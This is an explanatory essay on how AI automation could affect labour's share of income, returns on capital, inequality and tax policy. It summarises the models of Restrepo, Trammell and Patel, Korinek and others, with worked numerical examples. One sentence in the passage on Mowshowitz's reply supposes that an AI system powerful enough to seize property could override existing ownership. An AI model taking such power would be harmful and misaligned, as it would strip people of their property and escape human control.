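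The investment boom raises profits before AI replaces any workers, because chipmakers and builders earn money as soon as they sell to data centres. Crosby cites official figures showing that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent, or $400.9 billion at an annual rate, in the second quarter. If pay stayed the same, that increase would lower employees' share of a $33 trillion economy from 50 to 49.4 per cent. The profit figures do not separate AI suppliers from oil companies or banks.

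Productivity, measured as output per hour, rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average annual rate since 1947. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 per cent for that quarter alone, but quarterly rates are volatile, and the rate a year earlier was 5.2 per cent. Growth has been faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, when it averaged 1.5 per cent. AI may account for some of the improvement, though about half of the period since late 2019 came before generative AI was widely available.

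Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent in the third quarter. Unless prices fell faster, the labour share must have fallen again.

AI could also replace many workers in one occupation without visibly changing employees' share of national income. If an occupation that earns 1 per cent of all employees' pay lost a tenth of its jobs, and owners kept the savings, that share would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points.

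### What would distinguish the models

A falling labour share is compatible with several explanations, so it has to be read together with productivity and pay.

| Explanation | Output per hour | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms gain market power | Changes little | Lags behind prices | Falls |
| Compute does all essential work (Restrepo) | Grows with compute | Levels off at the cost of the compute that could replace people | Falls towards zero |
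| Essential tasks remain human (Jones and Tonetti) | Rises, then slows | Rises most in work machines cannot do | Holds steady or rises |
| People must steer and check (Catalini and colleagues) | Grows with the number of checked agents | Rises for those who steer and check | Settles above zero |

The best evidence would come from tracking the cost of one kind of work over time. Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,000 to process a batch of invoices and pays its bookkeepers $700 of that. If the firm and its rivals replace their bookkeepers with AI, the price should fall, and compute should account for a larger share of it. If the price stays at $1,000 and the firm keeps the savings as profit, it has market power, whatever technology it uses.

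Restrepo's model and that of Catalini and colleagues can be distinguished only at a later stage, when machines do nearly all the invoices and people only check them. Suppose the amount of checked machine work then doubles, while the number of checkers, their experience and the price of compute stay the same. In Restrepo's model, checkers' pay doesn't change, because compute could do the checking at the same cost as before. In Catalini and colleagues' model, with the values used earlier and other capital unchanged, checkers' pay rises by about 38 per cent. No published data yet allow this comparison across an economy.

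### Why returns could rise while machines are scarce

The yearly return on a machine is

return = (income after running costs − loss of value) / price of the machine

Suppose a server costs $100, brings in $50 a year after electricity and loses $20 of its value each year. The return is 30 per cent. Other firms will borrow to buy servers as long as loans cost less than that, and their competition for savings pushes up interest rates throughout the economy. As more servers come into use, customers pay less to use each one. Once a server brings in only $25 a year, its return falls to 5 per cent.

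Until now, returns have fallen in this way partly because each extra machine had fewer people available to use it. Machines that need no people would remove that limit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. In Yango's model, better AI raises the return on every kind of capital, and most of all on AI capital. Longer lives lower returns, because people save more for retirement. An ageing country could therefore adopt a lot of AI without a large rise in interest rates.

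Korinek suggests watching interest rates and share prices for signs that investors expect AGI, while acknowledging that financial markets are noisy. Rates might rise years before wages change.

Competition between AI companies can remove monopoly profits while scarce machines continue to earn a high return, and customers then receive much of the benefit. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey (2026) that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 2.4 times the spending bought 21 times the output each year, so a dollar bought nearly nine times as much as the year before. Some of this gain may not appear in national income data, because a customer who gets a much better answer for the same subscription has no more income than before.

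### Who collects the rents

An economic *rent* is income above what is needed to keep something in supply. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a job that costs $50 to do by machine: $30 for chips, $10 for energy, $2 for land and $8 for the use of a model. The other $50 is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the input that is hardest to get.

If chips are scarce, chipmakers and data centre owners can raise the cost of chips from $30 to $80. If chips are plentiful but only one company's model can do the job, that company can charge $58 instead of $8. If several models can do the job and nothing else is scarce, competition brings the price down to $50 and customers keep the difference. Software engineers who believe that cheap AI must make AI companies rich are describing the second case, and economists who believe that competition will pass all the savings on to customers are describing the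 third.

These rents are unlikely to last equally long. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, so a developer's lead may earn it high prices only briefly. New chip factories and power stations take years to build. Data such as an insurer's records of past claims can remain valuable for longer if rivals cannot obtain an equivalent. Nobody can make more land, but Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 per cent of world income goes to all natural resources, with few signs of an increase. That share could rise a great deal if robots and solar panels eventually filled much of the available land.

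### Trammell and Patel on inequality after automation

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past because capital and labour were complements, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and other people's wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence for the US that capital does not easily replace labour.

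They compare owners of capital to owners of wells in a desert. If ten wells each bring in $100 a day, their owners earn $1,000 a day in total. If the owners dig 90 more and the price of water falls until each well brings in $5, they earn $500 a day, and everybody else has cheap water. Under full automation, adding capital would no longer reduce its owners' income in this way. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, so their owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent.

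Income would then be distributed much as wealth is. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, according to Trammell and Patel, well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots.

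Inequality would continue to grow if the rich saved a larger share of their income or earned higher returns on their savings. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 12 per cent a year and saves 80 per cent of that income, while another has $100,000, earns 8 per cent and saves 20 per cent. The first family's wealth grows by 9.6 per cent a year and the second's by 1.6 per cent. After 30 years, the first family has about 970 times as much as the second, up from 100 times. The second family's wealth has still grown by 61 per cent, so inequality can grow without anyone becoming poorer.

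Trammell and Patel suggest that one reason returns might differ is that small savers can rarely invest in private companies, which held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They link the rise to technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. But AI might make such companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool, so the gap in returns is less certain than the gap in ownership.

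The same mechanism applies between countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. If machines can run without those workers, investors have less reason to build there. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but foreigners often own such resources, including about half of South Africa's.

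### How far the argument depends on a labour share of zero

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would fall to zero, rather than to 30 per cent, only if capital and labour were perfectly interchangeable or capital accumulated without limit. He cites Séb Krier as concluding basically the same thing, that Trammell and Patel describe a knife-edge case.

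In the models described so far, whether labour's share of income falls to zero depends more on whether capital keeps accumulating without limit than on whether machines are perfect substitutes for workers. So the dispute is largely about whether owners would always find it worthwhile to build more machines.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, and capital at first receives a third of income and earns 33 per cent a year before wear and tear. As capital accumulates, this return falls towards 11 per cent but never below it. If machines lose 5 per cent of their value a year, each new one still earns its owner at least 6 per cent, so owners may well keep building and push labour's share towards zero. If machines lose 20 per cent a year, as chips might, building stops being profitable when capital per worker is about six times its starting level, and labour keeps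 44 per cent of income. Better or cheaper machines would raise the minimum return and restart the building. If robots keep improving, labour's share could therefore fall towards zero under a range of assumptions, but automation alone doesn't guarantee it.

Inequality can also rise sharply without the labour share falling to zero. For example, a wealthy group might receive 20 per cent of labour income and 70 per cent of capital income. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the group would receive 40 per cent of all income. It would receive 55 per cent with a labour share of 30 per cent, and 70 per cent with a labour share of zero. Half of the increase would therefore occur by the time the labour share fell to 30 per cent, which Albrecht treats as the milder case.

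In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees that Piketty was wrong about the past but objects to several unstated assumptions in the essay he is answering, including that the world would go on supporting human life. That essay also assumes that today's owners keep their property. A government or an AI system powerful enough to seize that property could make the present distribution of shares irrelevant.

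An early sign of the world that Trammell and Patel describe would be capital that reproduces itself. Trammell discusses how to measure this in Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*. A simple indicator would be the hours of human work needed to make each new robot, counted across the supply chain from mining onwards. As long as that number stays high, building more robots still increases demand for human work.

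### What a levy on capital income could pay for

Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Labour income rises from 60 to 100, so workers as a group earn two thirds more. If their share had fallen to 6 per cent, their income would have stayed at 60. In the 10 per cent case, capital income rises from 40 to 900, and a 10 per cent levy on it would raise 90. If that were divided equally among an unchanged population, each person would get 90 per cent of the old average income on top of any wage.

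The money would buy less than this suggests if land and housing became expensive, and the levy would raise far less if output did not grow. If output stayed at 100 and the labour share fell to 10 per cent, the same levy would raise only 9, while workers would lose 50. Public finances are therefore at risk if the labour share falls well before output rises, especially where governments depend on taxing wages.

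A levy also slows growth if owners save less, and Trammell and Patel point out that this matters more when capital drives growth by itself. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, its owners reinvest half of their income, and a levy transfers a tenth of capital income to people who spend all of it. Growth then falls from 10 to 9 per cent a year. After 25 years output is 8.6 times its starting level instead of 10.8 times, a loss of about a fifth. People who own nothing would still be far better off with the levy, because without it they would receive no capital income.

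### Taxes, shares and public compute

The main proposals differ in where the money comes from and how easily owners can avoid paying.

| Response | What it draws on | Incentive cost | International problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers paid for by a flat consumption tax | All consumer spending | Little effect on saving, some on work | Rich people can move and spend abroad |
| Progressive tax on capital or its income | Wealth, profits, interest and rent | Less saving and slower growth | New investment goes elsewhere |
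| Tax on compute | Chips or the hours they run | Fewer data centres, including for research | Firms can buy computing from abroad |
| Tax on large inheritances | Wealth left to heirs | Probably less than taxing living savers | Families can move before the tax is due |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Their rental value | Very small | Land cannot move, but countries own very unequal amounts |
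| Broad ownership of shares | Profits of the companies owned | Small if the public pays the market price | Poor countries have little to invest |
| Public ownership of compute | Rent from data centres | Less private building if owners fear seizure | Countries without chips have nothing to share |

A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, does not penalise saving because it treats money spent now and money spent later alike. However, it doesn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, even though it discourages saving, because they want to limit political power as well as differences in spending. They would tax large inheritances especially. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less.

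Owners of capital can avoid a national tax by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all the income from both into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent, the second country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At 20 per cent, this takes just over two years. High returns would therefore make capital income a larger tax base but also let investors shift their capital away from the tax faster. Trammell and Patel think an effective tax would need global coordination, and they worry that the country attracting the most capital could outgrow the others until they could no longer put pressure on it.

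Land and other natural resources can't be moved to avoid a tax, but the tax can't raise more than they earn. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 and natural resources earn 5 per cent of it, a tax that took all of those earnings would raise only 50. Trammell and Patel object that this would leave most inequality untouched. Shared equally, though, the revenue would pay everyone half of the old average income, which might be enough to prevent poverty.

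In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so a tax on compute looks natural. If the amount of compute is fixed and the tax covers every use, the owners bear the whole tax. Users pay the same price as before, so wages do not change. Over time, however, the tax will lead investors to build less compute. The tax would also be hard to define, because a new chip may do twice as much work as the one it replaces without using more electricity.

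Public ownership of shares avoids some of these problems. In the example, a fund that owned a tenth of all capital would have an income of 90, the same as the levy raises. But to keep its tenth as the economy grew, it would have to reinvest the same share of its income as other owners do. If they reinvested half, the fund could pay out only 45. Buying the shares early would be cheaper. If capital were worth five years of output today, a tenth of it would cost half a year's output. It would cost much more once investors expected AGI.

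Giving shares directly to individuals would spread control more widely, but some people would sell theirs. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people can spend their assets might be needed to keep them and their heirs from losing their only source of income. For the very rich, they suggest a minimum rate of spending, which would stop the wealth of the most patient families from outgrowing everyone else's.

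Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource. A government could build data centres and share the rent, or give each person an equal right to some computing time, which they could use or sell. Unlike oil or land, data centres need new chips every few years, so they would soon be obsolete if the government paid out all the rent and reinvested none. A country that depended on foreign companies for its AI could tax domestic use of their services, but it could not easily claim the owners' profits.

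Korinek places income distribution first among eight policy challenges, but some of the others would affect how much income there is to redistribute. Stronger competition policy could lower the price of AI services, leaving customers with money that would otherwise be profit. Intellectual property law affects whether people are paid when their work is used to train a model. Changes in these two areas would mostly help customers and creators, and would do little for someone who owned nothing and whose labour had lost its value. Korinek also wants governments to test policies against several scenarios for AI. As a precaution, governments could pass a levy now that starts only if the labour share falls below a set level. The law would have to define the labour share carefully, because the two US measures already differ by about three percentage points.

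These policies all need a government willing to adopt them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in a democracy, since high incomes would no longer be needed to reward hard work. The harder problem is whether people whose work nobody needs would keep their political influence, since a general strike would do little harm to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread, but basing a tax system on that threat would be dangerous. If ownership were broadened while most people still earn wages, less redistribution would have to be negotiated later.
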